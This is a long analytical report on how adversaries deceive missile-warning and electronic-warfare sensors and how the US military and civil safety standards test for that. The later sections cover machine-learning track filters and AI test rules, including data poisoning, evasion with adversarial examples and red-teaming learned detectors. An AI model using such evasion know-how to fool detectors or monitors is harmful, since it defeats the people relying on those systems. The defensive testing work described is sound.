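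An adversary chooses when to deceive a warning system. A government that faked a nuclear attack in peacetime would risk provoking a real one against itself. It would have far more reason to blind or confuse an enemy's sensors just before attacking. Nobody has yet done that to a national warning system at the start of a nuclear war, so we can learn little from the record of past decades about what an attacker would try.

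The officers had handled the false data well, but there was confusion afterwards, and Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same people could have dealt with a real attack that followed a series of stray signals. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real one. An enemy could try to cause this on purpose.

### The satellites illuminated in 1975

In the autumn of 1975, strong infrared radiation from the Soviet Union temporarily blinded an American early-warning satellite. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2004), two other US Air Force satellites had similar trouble on 17 and 18 November with their horizon sensors, which satellites use to stay correctly pointed at the Earth.

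Many people in the Pentagon first suspected lasers, and Aviation Week (1975) ran the headline "Anti-Satellite Laser Use Suspected" that December. Donald Rumsfeld, the new Defense Secretary, then played this down, and the Pentagon attributed the radiation to fires from broken gas pipelines. The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow* later described an unusually large pipeline fire as the widely accepted cause. It also reported that there had been further blindings, including one in late 1982, and that officials did not suspect lasers in any of them.

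The brightness alone could not show whether the source was a gas fire or a laser. In a rough calculation, a very large gas fire might radiate a billion watts of infrared in all directions, which would deliver about 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre to a satellite 38,000 km away. A laser beam that had spread to a width of 1 km over the same distance would be equally bright if it carried only 0.04 watts. Absorption in the air would weaken both.

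Other measurements could distinguish a laser from a fire. A laser emits a much narrower range of wavelengths, and its narrow beam reaches only the satellite it is aimed at, whereas a fire shines on every satellite above its horizon. A sensor designed only to find rocket motors may not record enough to make either comparison, particularly if the radiation has saturated it. The gas-fire explanation is plausible and has lasted, but the official denial is not conclusive by itself because an accusation of laser attack would have been awkward during arms-control negotiations.

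The purpose of a laser can remain in doubt even when everyone agrees that it was used. In the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Thaw, U.S. Continues 'Hosing' of Soviet Satellites*, Air Force officials acknowledged aiming lasers at Soviet satellites that were trying to observe American missile launches, but said they were only measuring distances. Other intelligence sources, including Angelo Codevilla, a former chief staffer for the Senate Intelligence Committee, believed the aim was to disrupt the satellites' infrared equipment.

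In July 1976 President Ford ordered that critical military and intelligence satellites be made more survivable, mainly because the Soviet Union had been testing weapons that could destroy them, according to The Space Review's *Battle for the heavens*. The Pentagon later experimented with ways for satellites to detect a laser attack, as Laser Focus World's *Pentagon seeks to detect laser attacks on satellites* reports.

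In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised the alarms as false because their sensors had detected no missiles. A blinded satellite would also detect none, so checking an alarm against sensor data works only if the crew can tell that the sensor would have detected a real missile.

### Confirming a launch with two kinds of sensor

The United States checks warnings from its infrared satellites against radar, which relies on a different physical effect, a principle known as dual phenomenology. Hart and Goldwater called this a "fundamental and critical design feature" that had been in place for many years. A missile from the Soviet Union would take about 30 minutes to arrive, which left time to check both satellites and radar. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

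The 1980 system had three stages for weighing evidence. Duty officers first held a missile display conference. If a threat seemed possible, they called a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. The next stage was a missile attack conference with the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, duty officers held 3,703 routine conferences and another 147, about two a week, on possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater count four threat assessment conferences in that period and no missile attack conferences during or before it.

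The rule works well against independent faults. Suppose the satellites and the radars each give 6 false warnings a year, and each warning lasts ten minutes. Two warnings overlap if they start within ten minutes of each other, which gives a 20-minute window. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the expected number of overlaps is 6 × 6 × 20 / 525,600 a year, or one false confirmation in about 730 years. This assumes that no shared cause affects both kinds of sensor.

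A second sensor can reduce missed launches as well as false warnings. With the imaginary detector described earlier, a threshold that gives 6 false warnings a year misses 10% of launches. If both sensors use a lower threshold, each gives 60 false warnings a year and misses 3% of launches. Requiring both to agree then produces one false confirmation in about seven years and misses about 6% of launches.

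Requiring both satellites and radar to confirm an attack makes one much harder to fake, because an enemy must deceive both kinds of sensor with signals that agree on the place, time and number of missiles. But if the rule is strict, it also makes a real attack easier to hide, because the enemy needs to defeat only one kind of sensor. A jammed radar could then cancel a correct warning from the satellites.

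American officers did not apply the rule so mechanically. BMEWS showed them signs of ECM, and a radar that went blind just after the satellites reported launches would have alarmed them. SAC could also take precautions before any confirmation. Until June 1980, its duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber crews at any indication of an attack. After the false alarms, the officer normally had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors.

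The direct lines from sensors to command posts mattered as much as the sensors, but not every sensor had them. In 1980 the satellites and the newest submarine-warning radars sent data straight to all four main command posts. BMEWS and the other radars sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. A false message from NORAD could therefore look like a BMEWS report, as it did that June, and the other posts had no BMEWS data of their own to check it against.

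Real rockets pass both the infrared and radar tests because they have hot motors and reflect radar. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Soviet submarines fired four missiles for training in March 1980, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket appeared on Russian warning radars. In such cases, both kinds of sensor could correctly detect a launch, but officers would still have to decide whether it was an attack. Decoys that a missile releases to draw away defensive interceptors are a different problem, because by then the launch is no longer in doubt.

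In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) assured Carter that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was no chance of an irreversible response. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought this was too optimistic, because officers might have reacted more strongly if one of the false alarms had coincided with a Soviet test launch or a political crisis.

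Brown's memorandum gives 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. If these came at random and each flight lasted half an hour, the chance that one would overlap with a 32-minute alarm was about 1 in 150. An accidental false alarm was therefore unlikely to coincide with a real test launch, but an enemy who could cause a false alarm could time it to begin during one.

### Machine learning in the warning system

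The Space Force now has to judge thousands of possible missile events a month, and more sensitive satellites produce more false tracks. Northrop Grumman developed a tool called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning to help, with delivery planned for early 2025. C4ISRNET, a military technology publication, reported that the company intended the tool for the Space-Based Infrared System.

The software learns from real recordings and compares each track with profiles of features such as speed, shape and altitude. If a track does not look like a real missile, the software flags it as doubtful for an operator to judge. John Stengel, who directs that part of the company's business, told C4ISRNET that the software was meant to assist people, not replace them.

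This is safer than letting the software delete tracks, since the operator can still catch a real missile that the software has wrongly marked as doubtful. How often the operator would catch one depends on how carefully people check tracks that are nearly always harmless. Suppose the system handles 5,000 tracks a month, and the software marks 4,900 harmless ones as doubtful, along with 1% of real launches. With 20 launches a year, the doubtful tracks would include one real missile every five years on average, among 294,000 harmless ones. An operator who had seen the software be right that often would find it hard to check the next track carefully.

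An enemy could make this worse by disguising a missile just enough that a tired operator dismisses it. New weapons may have the same effect without any disguise. Stengel said that when countries modify their weapons or introduce new ones, the company has to add them to the training scenarios. Until it does, the software may not recognize a new missile, and an enemy can avoid test flights that would reveal how the missile behaves.

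The Space Force is also replacing the ground system that processes the satellites' data. On 23 September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted the second delivery of the replacement, the Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). Space Operations Command (2025) said it would make missile warning faster, more accurate and more resistant to cyber-attacks. The new software processes data from existing satellites, and the Space Force intends to use it for their successors too.

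The announcement does not mention machine learning, but SciTec (2025), the developer, advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning at every level of the software. The company credits this and better image processing with a dramatic increase in sensitivity, and says the system can detect more and stealthier threats sooner and follow them for longer. SciTec won the main production contract in 2022 after a 12-month prototype competition, and a second contract after a nine-month "fly-off", so the Space Force had compared working software before it chose.

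Neither announcement gives a rate of false alarms or missed launches, with or without enemy interference, so the greater sensitivity could come partly from a lower detection threshold. Protection against cyber-attacks can stop an intruder from altering the software or its data, but it does not stop light from a laser or decoy from entering the satellite's telescope, and the software receives the resulting signal as a genuine measurement.

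SciTec planned four more major deliveries within 24 months of October 2025 and said that it could now add improvements continuously. Frequent updates let engineers respond quickly to a new missile or form of ECM. But retraining a learned component may change which signals it misclassifies, so engineers have to determine each time how much of the earlier test evidence still applies.

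## How military requirements and tests include an enemy, 1970s to 2026

The US armed forces have a formal procedure for determining whether a sensor will work against an enemy. Intelligence analysts describe the weapons and jammers the sensor will probably meet. Engineers write requirements based on those threats, testers imitate the threats in laboratories and on ranges, and an office independent of the developers judges the results. When an enemy changes its equipment, the armed forces update the sensor's software and should test it again. The Pentagon published unclassified summaries of the results for decades, so outsiders can follow the whole procedure.

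The most direct method is to test against the enemy's own equipment. By 1974 American testers had released flares against real Atoll missiles. Testing with a captured missile shows how it really behaves, including in ways that no analyst would have predicted. But testers seldom have an enemy's newest equipment, so most tests use imitations, and someone has to check how closely each one matches the original.

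### From an intelligence report to a test

A US weapon programme works from a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report (VOLT), a classified document on the threats its system may face at particular dates. Equipment often stays in service for twenty years or more, so analysts have to forecast some threats that do not exist yet.

The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has run a joint unit with the Defense Intelligence Agency since 2000 to connect intelligence with tests. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)* describes the unit's work in fiscal year 2025. TETRA's analysts reviewed the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report for the American missile defence system, pointed out emerging threats and passed DOT&E's comments to the report's author. Testers use the VOLT report to plan tests and decide which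 imitation threats to build.

The requirements then name threats that the system must handle. In a 2022 report on EPAWSS, which protects F-15 fighters, DOT&E mentions the radio transmitters that the system "is required to engage" and says the Air Force had tested the jamming against "a sample of required threats". Naming threats gives the buyer a definite standard to hold the contractor to. It also encourages the contractor to design for the list, although an enemy may use threats that are not on it.

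Testers can imitate an enemy radar with two kinds of simulator. A simple simulator transmits the radar's signals without reacting to anything, which is enough to check whether a warning receiver recognises them. A closed-loop simulator also receives the jamming and processes it as the real radar would, so testers can see whether the jamming makes the simulator lose its target. To build a closed-loop simulator, engineers need to know how the enemy radar processes signals as well as what it transmits.

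The same distinction applies to tests of ECCM, where the simulator simulates the jammer's signals. Changing frequency protects a radar far less against a jammer that retunes quickly, so a test in which the jammer followed a fixed script would greatly overstate the radar's resistance to jamming.

TETRA oversees the comparison of simulators with the real threats, including estimates of how much they may differ. In fiscal 2025 it oversaw 14 such comparisons and completed 20 threat models, half for radio frequencies and half for infrared and other optical systems. It also delivered more than 50 detailed closed-loop models. Its database covers about 3,380 threats and a little over 2,000 simulators, targets, models and pieces of foreign equipment. More than a thousand threats would therefore have no equivalent for testing, even if each of those items represented a different threat.

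### An independent judge

Congress created DOT&E in 1983 after a Senate vote of 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to the Defense Secretary. The letter cites the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. In 1986 Congress also made DOT&E responsible for live-fire testing. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) links that decision to allegations that Army officials had misled legislators about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

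The director reports to the Defense Secretary and to Congress, which gives the office some independence from the people who develop and buy weapons. That independence is especially useful when choosing the threats for a test, because a programme manager who wants to start production on time has a reason to prefer an old jammer that the sensor can already handle.

The armed services run the tests, but for programmes on its oversight list, DOT&E approves the test plans and later writes its own report. The office judges whether the system is effective (able to do its job in realistic conditions), suitable (which covers reliability and maintenance) and able to survive attack. It also judges whether the test was adequate, since a sensor may pass only because the test was too easy.

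DOT&E approved 87 individual test plans and 28 broader strategies in fiscal year 2025, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). It rejected one of each because the services had not provided enough resources to check their simulations. It also assessed the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. The reasons for the shortfalls included unrealistic test ranges and unvalidated simulations.

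Only 4 of the 11 systems that DOT&E could judge for effectiveness were fully effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. With so few systems, a result at least that low would occur by chance about one year in five. According to the report, testers also used cyber-attacks more often than electromagnetic ones. A system may therefore be judged survivable mainly on the basis of attempts to hack it, with little evidence of how well it resists jamming.

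DOT&E also has a Center for Countermeasures, which described its mission in 2017 as independent testing of countermeasures and counter-countermeasures for American and foreign weapons and sensors. Its staff also help examine foreign equipment, so what they learn from a captured seeker can inform a test of an American flare. According to DOT&E, in fiscal 2025 the centre identified a way to simulate an enemy aiming lasers at the sensors of an autonomous Army transport vehicle. The vehicle navigates partly by lidar, which measures distances with laser light and which an enemy's laser could degrade.

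### What sixty clean runs support

Suppose testers simulate 60 missile attacks while a jammer tries to hide the missile, and the warning sensor detects every one. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 60 successes is (1 − p)^60. A sensor that fails 4.9% of the time would have a clean record only about once in twenty such tests. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 4.9%. After n runs without a failure, the limit is

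p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n when n is large.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 60 runs would raise the limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

The runs must also be independent. Testers may learn little more from ten passes on one afternoon, with the same weather, flight path and jammer settings, than from one pass.

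The limit also depends on how the enemy chooses its attacks. Suppose the 60 runs consisted of ten against each of six jammers. The limit of 4.9% would apply to an enemy who used all six equally often, but an enemy who knew which one worked best would use it every time. The testers would have only ten runs against that jammer, so the failure rate could be as high as 26%.

The calculation gives no limit on the failure rate against a seventh jammer that the testers did not have. If that jammer always worked and the enemy used it in half of its attacks, the sensor would fail in at least half of them, even with a perfect test record.

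Accidental false alarms are much easier to bound. The imaginary warning system described earlier judges 5,000 candidate tracks a month. Six months without a false warning would provide 30,000 clean trials, enough to show that the false-alarm probability is at most about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary operation supplies these trials without extra testing, but they do not include the enemy's best deception, which the enemy has good reason to save for a war.

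### The F-15's self-protection system

The Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS) detects and locates enemy radars, warns the crew of an F-15 and can jam the radars or release decoys. The Air Force finished the system's main operational test in January 2024. DOT&E's public summary, *F-15 Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS)*, calls the system effective "in the environment in which it was tested". It describes performance as "unknown in modern combat environments", because the ranges and simulators needed to test the system in those environments are lacking.

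The evidence came from three kinds of test.

| Test | Date | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory in Ohio | December 2023 | Whether EPAWSS recognised radars among realistic background signals |
| Laboratory in California | July 2023 | How well it jammed two closed-loop threat simulators |
| Flights in Florida and Nevada | August 2023 to January 2024 | How well it located radars, and whether missions succeeded |

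The flights could not show whether the jamming worked, because the simulated threats on the ranges were not good enough and the Air Force had not collected comparison data from flights without EPAWSS. Those data matter because some attacks fail even without countermeasures. In Jackman's simulations, the jet escaped about a fifth of the missiles with two-colour seekers without releasing any flares. Someone who tested only with flares would credit the flares with those escapes too.

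In the limited data, EPAWSS's jamming also performed differently on the ground and in flight. DOT&E therefore called the jamming only "potentially effective" and recommended a thorough evaluation against modern threat simulators, this time with comparison data.

The Air Force did not wait for that evaluation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15 EW Suite Declared 'Effective'* reports that the Air Force approved full-rate production in early 2025 and gave Boeing a $615.8 million contract to install the equipment. This may have been reasonable, since the alternative was to keep flying with the older equipment that EPAWSS replaces. But the Air Force could not learn from the test how much protection it was buying against a modern enemy.

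Better ranges would solve only part of the problem. According to the magazine, the Air Force keeps some activities off open-air ranges because adversaries could watch them. An enemy who watched a realistic test might learn how to defeat the system. Simulation avoids that risk, but it is only as good as its model of the enemy.

DOT&E limited its verdict on the Navy's Next Generation Jammer in a similar way. FlightGlobal quotes DOT&E's finding that the new jammer did at least as well as the old one "against the threats tested on the open-air test ranges". In this case the comparison gave the Navy some evidence of what it would gain, but only against those threats.

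### Missing jammers and threat models

The shortage that limited the EPAWSS test affects many other programmes. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its March 2026 annual report, DOT&E asks for more radar and jammer simulators, and more kinds of them, to match the density of signals in a modern war. It also wants aircraft with modern radars and digital jammers that can play enemy fighters. The Army no longer has its own fighter aircraft for testing the ECCM of its air defence radars, so it has to borrow aircraft from the other services.

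Simulation has similar gaps. The intelligence agencies had validated only two threat models for recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes. If testers ran each model thirty times without a failure, they could put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate against each threat. They would have no comparable bound for any other missile. DOT&E says that rival powers are now developing weapons faster than American engineers can produce validated, detailed models.

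Testing space-based missile warning requires its own equipment. DOT&E wants ground chambers where testers can expose satellites to lasers and high-power microwaves, and realistic imitation threats in several orbits. Both would help testers learn how an infrared warning satellite behaves when someone tries to blind it. The Missile Defense Agency also needs a detailed simulation of its whole system, but funding for one such project ended in fiscal 2024.

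DOT&E has an interest in larger test budgets, so its list of needs is also a request for money. But it names specific shortages, such as the two models, and has limited its own verdicts because of them. Congress was also concerned, and asked for action on what the title of its request calls "serious deficiencies in electronic protection" (electronic protection is the current name for ECCM). DOT&E lists its response as complete.

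### Fewer testers and less public evidence

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff and end its contractor support. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year by removing functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut the office's civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, shows how the cuts affected the groups that oversee different kinds of weapons.

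| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Total of all groups in the table | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The May figures add up to 89 instead of 126, so the cut was either 66% or 76%, depending on which total is right. Either way, the office had regained some posts by January.

The order also ended the work that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre, did for DOT&E, which included analysing and storing its test data. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reports that the institute received a notice ending all its tasks for the office. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, quoting GAO, says the remaining staff could not use the institute's central collection of test data for about two months.

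DOT&E's staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to oversee, or programmes in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense names electronic warfare as one of the fields that lost expertise. These accounts come from the people who had to take on the extra work, and it may take years to learn whether more faulty weapons reached the troops. The share of adequate tests in fiscal 2025 was similar to earlier years, but the services had planned many of those tests before the cuts.

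The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had ended or merged, and the office decided it no longer needed to oversee others. Most rapid acquisition programmes are not on the list, which by February 2026 included 15 of roughly 110 efforts under the main rapid procedure. GAO was concerned that the services might be using that procedure to avoid operational tests. A learned detector bought this way could enter service without DOT&E evaluating it.

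On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. POGO, a group that campaigns for government oversight, found on 17 August that the files were still available to anyone who knew their addresses. But viewing the current oversight list required a government access card. According to Defense News, an official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to compile detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.

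The concern has some merit, because an enemy who reads that nobody has tested a system against modern jammers learns what to try first. AI also makes it easier to combine such remarks from thousands of pages. But the reports were unclassified, and the law requires an unclassified version each year. Adversaries had plenty of time to copy the old reports, so hiding them now mainly inconveniences legislators, journalists and researchers. Withholding future reports would keep more information from an enemy, but the public would then have to rely on the Pentagon's assurance that a warning system works.

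### When the threat or the software changes

A test verdict starts to go out of date once the enemy changes its equipment. EPAWSS recognises radars using a mission data file that lists the characteristics of known threats. When a new radar appears, or an old one starts to use new signals, specialists update the file and send it to the squadrons. The Israeli pilots whose jammers could not detect the SA-2's new frequencies in 1970 needed this kind of update.

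DOT&E found that the software for producing the EPAWSS files was hard to use and too slow to meet the Air Force's updated requirements. The squadron responsible for the files had reported 20 deficiencies in the software. The aircraft's equipment might therefore be able to handle a new radar for some time before anyone supplied the data needed to recognise it.

The Department of Defense's Manual 5000.99, *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), requires testers to use the latest intelligence and realistic threats, including AI-based ones. Each programme must also explain how it will re-evaluate the system in service as the system and the threats change.

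Testers can re-evaluate a data file more easily than a learned detector. If an engineer changes the entry for one radar, the other entries stay the same, so testers can focus on that radar and any others that resemble it. Retraining a learned detector can change its response to any signal, so sixty clean runs with the old version are much weaker evidence about the new one. If software deliveries are as frequent as those planned for FORGE, testers may face this problem several times a year.

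### The rules for learned systems

DOT&E issued a separate manual for AI, *DOD Manual 5000.101*, in December 2024. It mainly covers supervised learning, the method most likely to be used to train a missile-warning detector, and explicitly applies to the missile defence system, among others. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature.

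The manual divides data into four sets. Developers fit the model to a training set and adjust it with a validation set. They share a third set with the testers, so that both can measure performance in the same way. The fourth, the independent test set, is for the testers alone. It must have no examples in common with the other three and must include both familiar and unfamiliar conditions.

Keeping the fourth set secret prevents developers from tuning the detector to the test, deliberately or not, but it does not make the test adversarial. If the set contains 1,000 launches and the detector finds all of them, testers can put an upper bound of about 0.3% on its miss rate for launches drawn at random from the same mixture. An enemy instead searches for a signal that the detector gets wrong.

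The rules on live-fire testing therefore matter more. They require such tests to include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Data poisoning means tampering with the data used to train or test a model. Evasion means deceiving the finished model, including with adversarial examples. The manual also directs testers to seek contracts that give them the model's structure and trained parameters. Testers can then calculate which small changes to a signal would most affect the detector's score, which makes the test much more demanding than guessing would.

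But the manual does not specify how many attacks testers should try, how much they should assume the enemy knows, or how often an attack may succeed before the system fails the test. The part about testing the model by itself says that tests "may" include evaluation under adversarial attack. The glossary defines extraction as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which is ordinary data analysis. In AI security, the word usually means stealing a model or its training data by sending it queries. A tester who followed the glossary could therefore meet the requirement without trying to steal either.

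A test of a missile-warning detector also has to account for what an enemy can physically produce. Someone with a copy of the model can change any number in a recording, but an enemy has to create the change with a real motor, decoy or laser, seen through the atmosphere. Testers who allow every digital change may reject a detector for weaknesses that no enemy can use, while testers who allow only the decoys already in the threat document may miss a cheap new decoy that works because of how the model learned. The manual does not specify where between these extremes a test should fall.

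Its provisions on retraining are more definite. Test plans must explain when and how often developers retrain the model, and which tests they will then repeat. Programmes need criteria for when a system in service must go back for testing. Testers must also support ways to restore an earlier version if a new one performs badly. For a warning system, that could keep a bad update from lasting long if someone notices the problem, but an update that made the detector miss one rare type of missile might go unnoticed until an enemy fired one.

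Operational tests come late, when a redesign is expensive. A Pentagon guidebook of February 2025 covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, when engineers are still looking for faults to correct. If they find a weakness to evasion at that stage, they can change the sensor or add a measurement. At the end of a programme, the easiest remedy is often to warn users.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA)'s SABER programme aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, for battlefield AI systems. The team is meant to combine physical, AI, cyber and electronic attacks. A warning detector that passes tests against each attack separately might still fail when an enemy combines them, for example by using a jammer to weaken the signal from a missile and a decoy to make what remains look like a fire.

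Enemy jammers may also learn. TETRA is developing models of AI-driven jammers, and in fiscal 2025 it studied 38 projects on AI in electronic warfare. Unlike a recorded set of signals, such a model could change its attack during a test, as an adaptive adversary would. It would also be harder to validate than a conventional simulator, which engineers can check by comparing its signals with those of the real jammer. A learning jammer may behave differently in every engagement, and intelligence agencies may not see its wartime behavior until a war begins.

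In March 2026 DOT&E announced that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" their policy, guidance and manuals, as part of Hegseth's effort to field weapons faster. It wants to combine developers' tests with operational ones and to use data from the whole life of a programme. This would give testers of a learned detector far more recordings, but the developer's own tests would not include attacks that the developer had not thought of. DOT&E also says that judging AI systems requires more experts in software and data analysis, and it plans to study which skills the recent cuts removed.

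## How civil functional-safety standards treat deliberate deception, 1998 to 2026

Engineers in civil industries also have to trust devices that may never face a real emergency. A sensor meant to stop a petrol tank from overflowing may go decades without being needed, and nobody will flood the site with petrol to test it. Many industries base their assurance of such devices on IEC 61508, a standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) began publishing in 1998. Other standards for factories, railways and cars are derived from it. IEC published a second edition in 2010 and has nearly finished a third.

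### From a hazard to a target

IEC 61508 starts with the dangerous equipment and works towards the electronics. Suppose the petrol tank has an ordinary control system that stops the pump when the tank is full. Analysts list what could go wrong, including an overflow and a fire, and estimate that the control system will let the tank overfill once in 10 years. The owner decides that one overflow in 50,000 years would be tolerable. The tank therefore needs a separate safety function, such as a level sensor that closes a valve, and the highest acceptable chance that it fails when needed is

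tolerable frequency / frequency of demands = (1/50,000) / (1/10) = 1/5,000

Engineers then look up the safety integrity level (SIL) that contains this number.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

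The middle column applies to functions needed no more than once a year, and the right-hand column to functions needed more often or continuously. The tank valve must meet SIL 3.

The table stops at SIL 4 because IEC considers its strictest target the best that relatively complex systems can achieve at present. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the first part of the third edition, sets that target for a single system at one failure in 100,000 demands, or one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

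The imaginary warning system from earlier would not reach even SIL 1. At a threshold of 3.72 it misses 1 launch in 10, which is just outside the table's range. Its six false warnings a year come to about 7 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, roughly 70 times the weakest limit in the right-hand column. A factory could usually treat a false alarm as a safe failure, because the alarm only stops production. A false warning of a nuclear attack is dangerous, so engineers would need separate targets for missed launches and false warnings.

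### Breakdowns and design errors

Engineers calculate the rate of random hardware faults from records of how often similar parts break. Suppose the tank's level sensor breaks in a dangerous way once in 500 years on average, and nobody notices until the next yearly test. If the failure rate is λ and the time between tests is T, the chance that the sensor is already broken rises from 0 just after a test to about λT just before the next one. The average is

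chance of failure on demand = λT / 2 = (1/500 × 1) / 2 = 1/1,000

Testing every three months would reduce it to 1 in 4,000, which is still not enough for the tank.

Systematic faults need different treatment because records of broken parts do not reveal design errors. IEC 61508 has never treated software errors as random, though critics sometimes say it does. IEC writes that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", and bases its requirements for them on industrial experience and judgement.

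Those requirements concern how people work. Developers have to trace each requirement through the design to a test, use techniques that the standard recommends more strongly at higher levels, and have sufficiently independent people check the results. The software part of IEC (2026) adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change. A developer who meets all the requirements for a level may claim that level's failure target.

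That claim is a convention, since nobody has measured the software's failure rate. Measuring it would require an impossible amount of testing. By the rule used earlier for clean test runs, showing that a system fails dangerously no more than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night. Careful development very probably reduces errors, but the step from a careful process to a particular failure rate rests on industry's past experience with software that people wrote.

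Aviation takes a similar approach with its design assurance levels, which run from A, the strictest, to E. Level A is for components whose errors could contribute to a catastrophe, and level D is for those whose errors could cause only minor trouble. The software standard, DO-178C, does not assign software a failure rate either. It has 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. Analysts still calculate failure probabilities for hardware, with a limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

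### Two channels and one deception

Engineers usually reach 1 in 5,000 with sensors that fail once in 1,000 demands by installing two and letting either one close the valve. If the sensors fail independently, both fail once in a million demands (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The average is slightly worse if a technician tests both on the same day, because both are then most likely to be broken just before the next test. Squaring λt and averaging over the year gives (λT)²/3, or about 1.3 in a million.

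No designer could claim either figure, because IEC's limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to a single system however many channels it has. Real channels are never fully independent. A flood can drown both, or one technician can calibrate both wrongly. Engineers allow for this with a factor β, the share of each channel's failures that have a cause in common with the other's. If each channel fails with probability p, then

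chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 5%, this is 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

If one failure in twenty has a common cause, the pair is about fifty times less reliable than multiplying the two sensors' failure probabilities suggests. The second sensor is still well worth having, since the pair comfortably meets the tank's target. Engineers who use IEC 61508 have long known that common causes dominate such calculations, and the new hardware part (IEC, 2026) adds requirements on common causes.

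Suppose the two channels are missile-warning sensors, and an enemy has a decoy that fools both. The product rule does not cover this case, because its inputs are the rates at which the sensors break, and neither sensor has broken. Even if a cautious engineer set β to 100%, the table would give 1 in 1,000, which is still a rate of breakdowns.

The calculation requires two other numbers, the fraction q of attacks in which the enemy uses the decoy and the probability s that the decoy fools both sensors. The pair of sensors then fails in a fraction qs of attacks. If q is 0.5 and s is 0.8, that is 40%, nearly 8,000 times the figure for a 5% common cause. Testers can estimate s by trying the decoy on the sensors, but they cannot estimate q from past records because the enemy chooses how often to use the decoy.

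Making the channels different from each other can lower s, as when American officers check infrared satellites against radar. Engineers have to try to build the decoy to find out how much harder this makes the enemy's task, because failure rates do not show it.

Braband and Schäbe (2021), in *Safety vs. Security*, apply the idea of common causes to attackers. They judge that similar faults in both components of a two-component design are so unlikely to occur at nearly the same time that engineers can neglect them, as long as no common cause disables both at once. Their examples of such causes are encryption switched off on both sides, default keys and outdated algorithms. An auditor can check the equipment for each of these, but a decoy is harder to look for because it exists only in the enemy's arsenal.

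### Attackers in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 has excluded protection against attackers since its first edition. Braband (2015), in *EC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, explains that the second edition nevertheless provided for a threat analysis as part of the risk assessment. But Braband, who works on railway safety at Siemens, wrote that the standard "only tells you WHAT to do but not HOW" and refers engineers to security standards. EN 50129, the railway standard derived from it, has gone further since the 1990s by requiring a chapter on unauthorised access in every safety case.

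The 2025 draft of the third edition is more explicit, requiring analysts to consider "malevolent and unauthorised actions" when they study hazards, in every relevant phase of the system's life. The next item in the list excludes precautions against unauthorised people damaging or otherwise adversely affecting the system's functional safety. If a cybersecurity assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable risk, the draft calls protective measures essential throughout development and use. For details, it refers readers to the IEC 62443 standards on the security of industrial control systems and the ISO/IEC 27000 standards on information security management.

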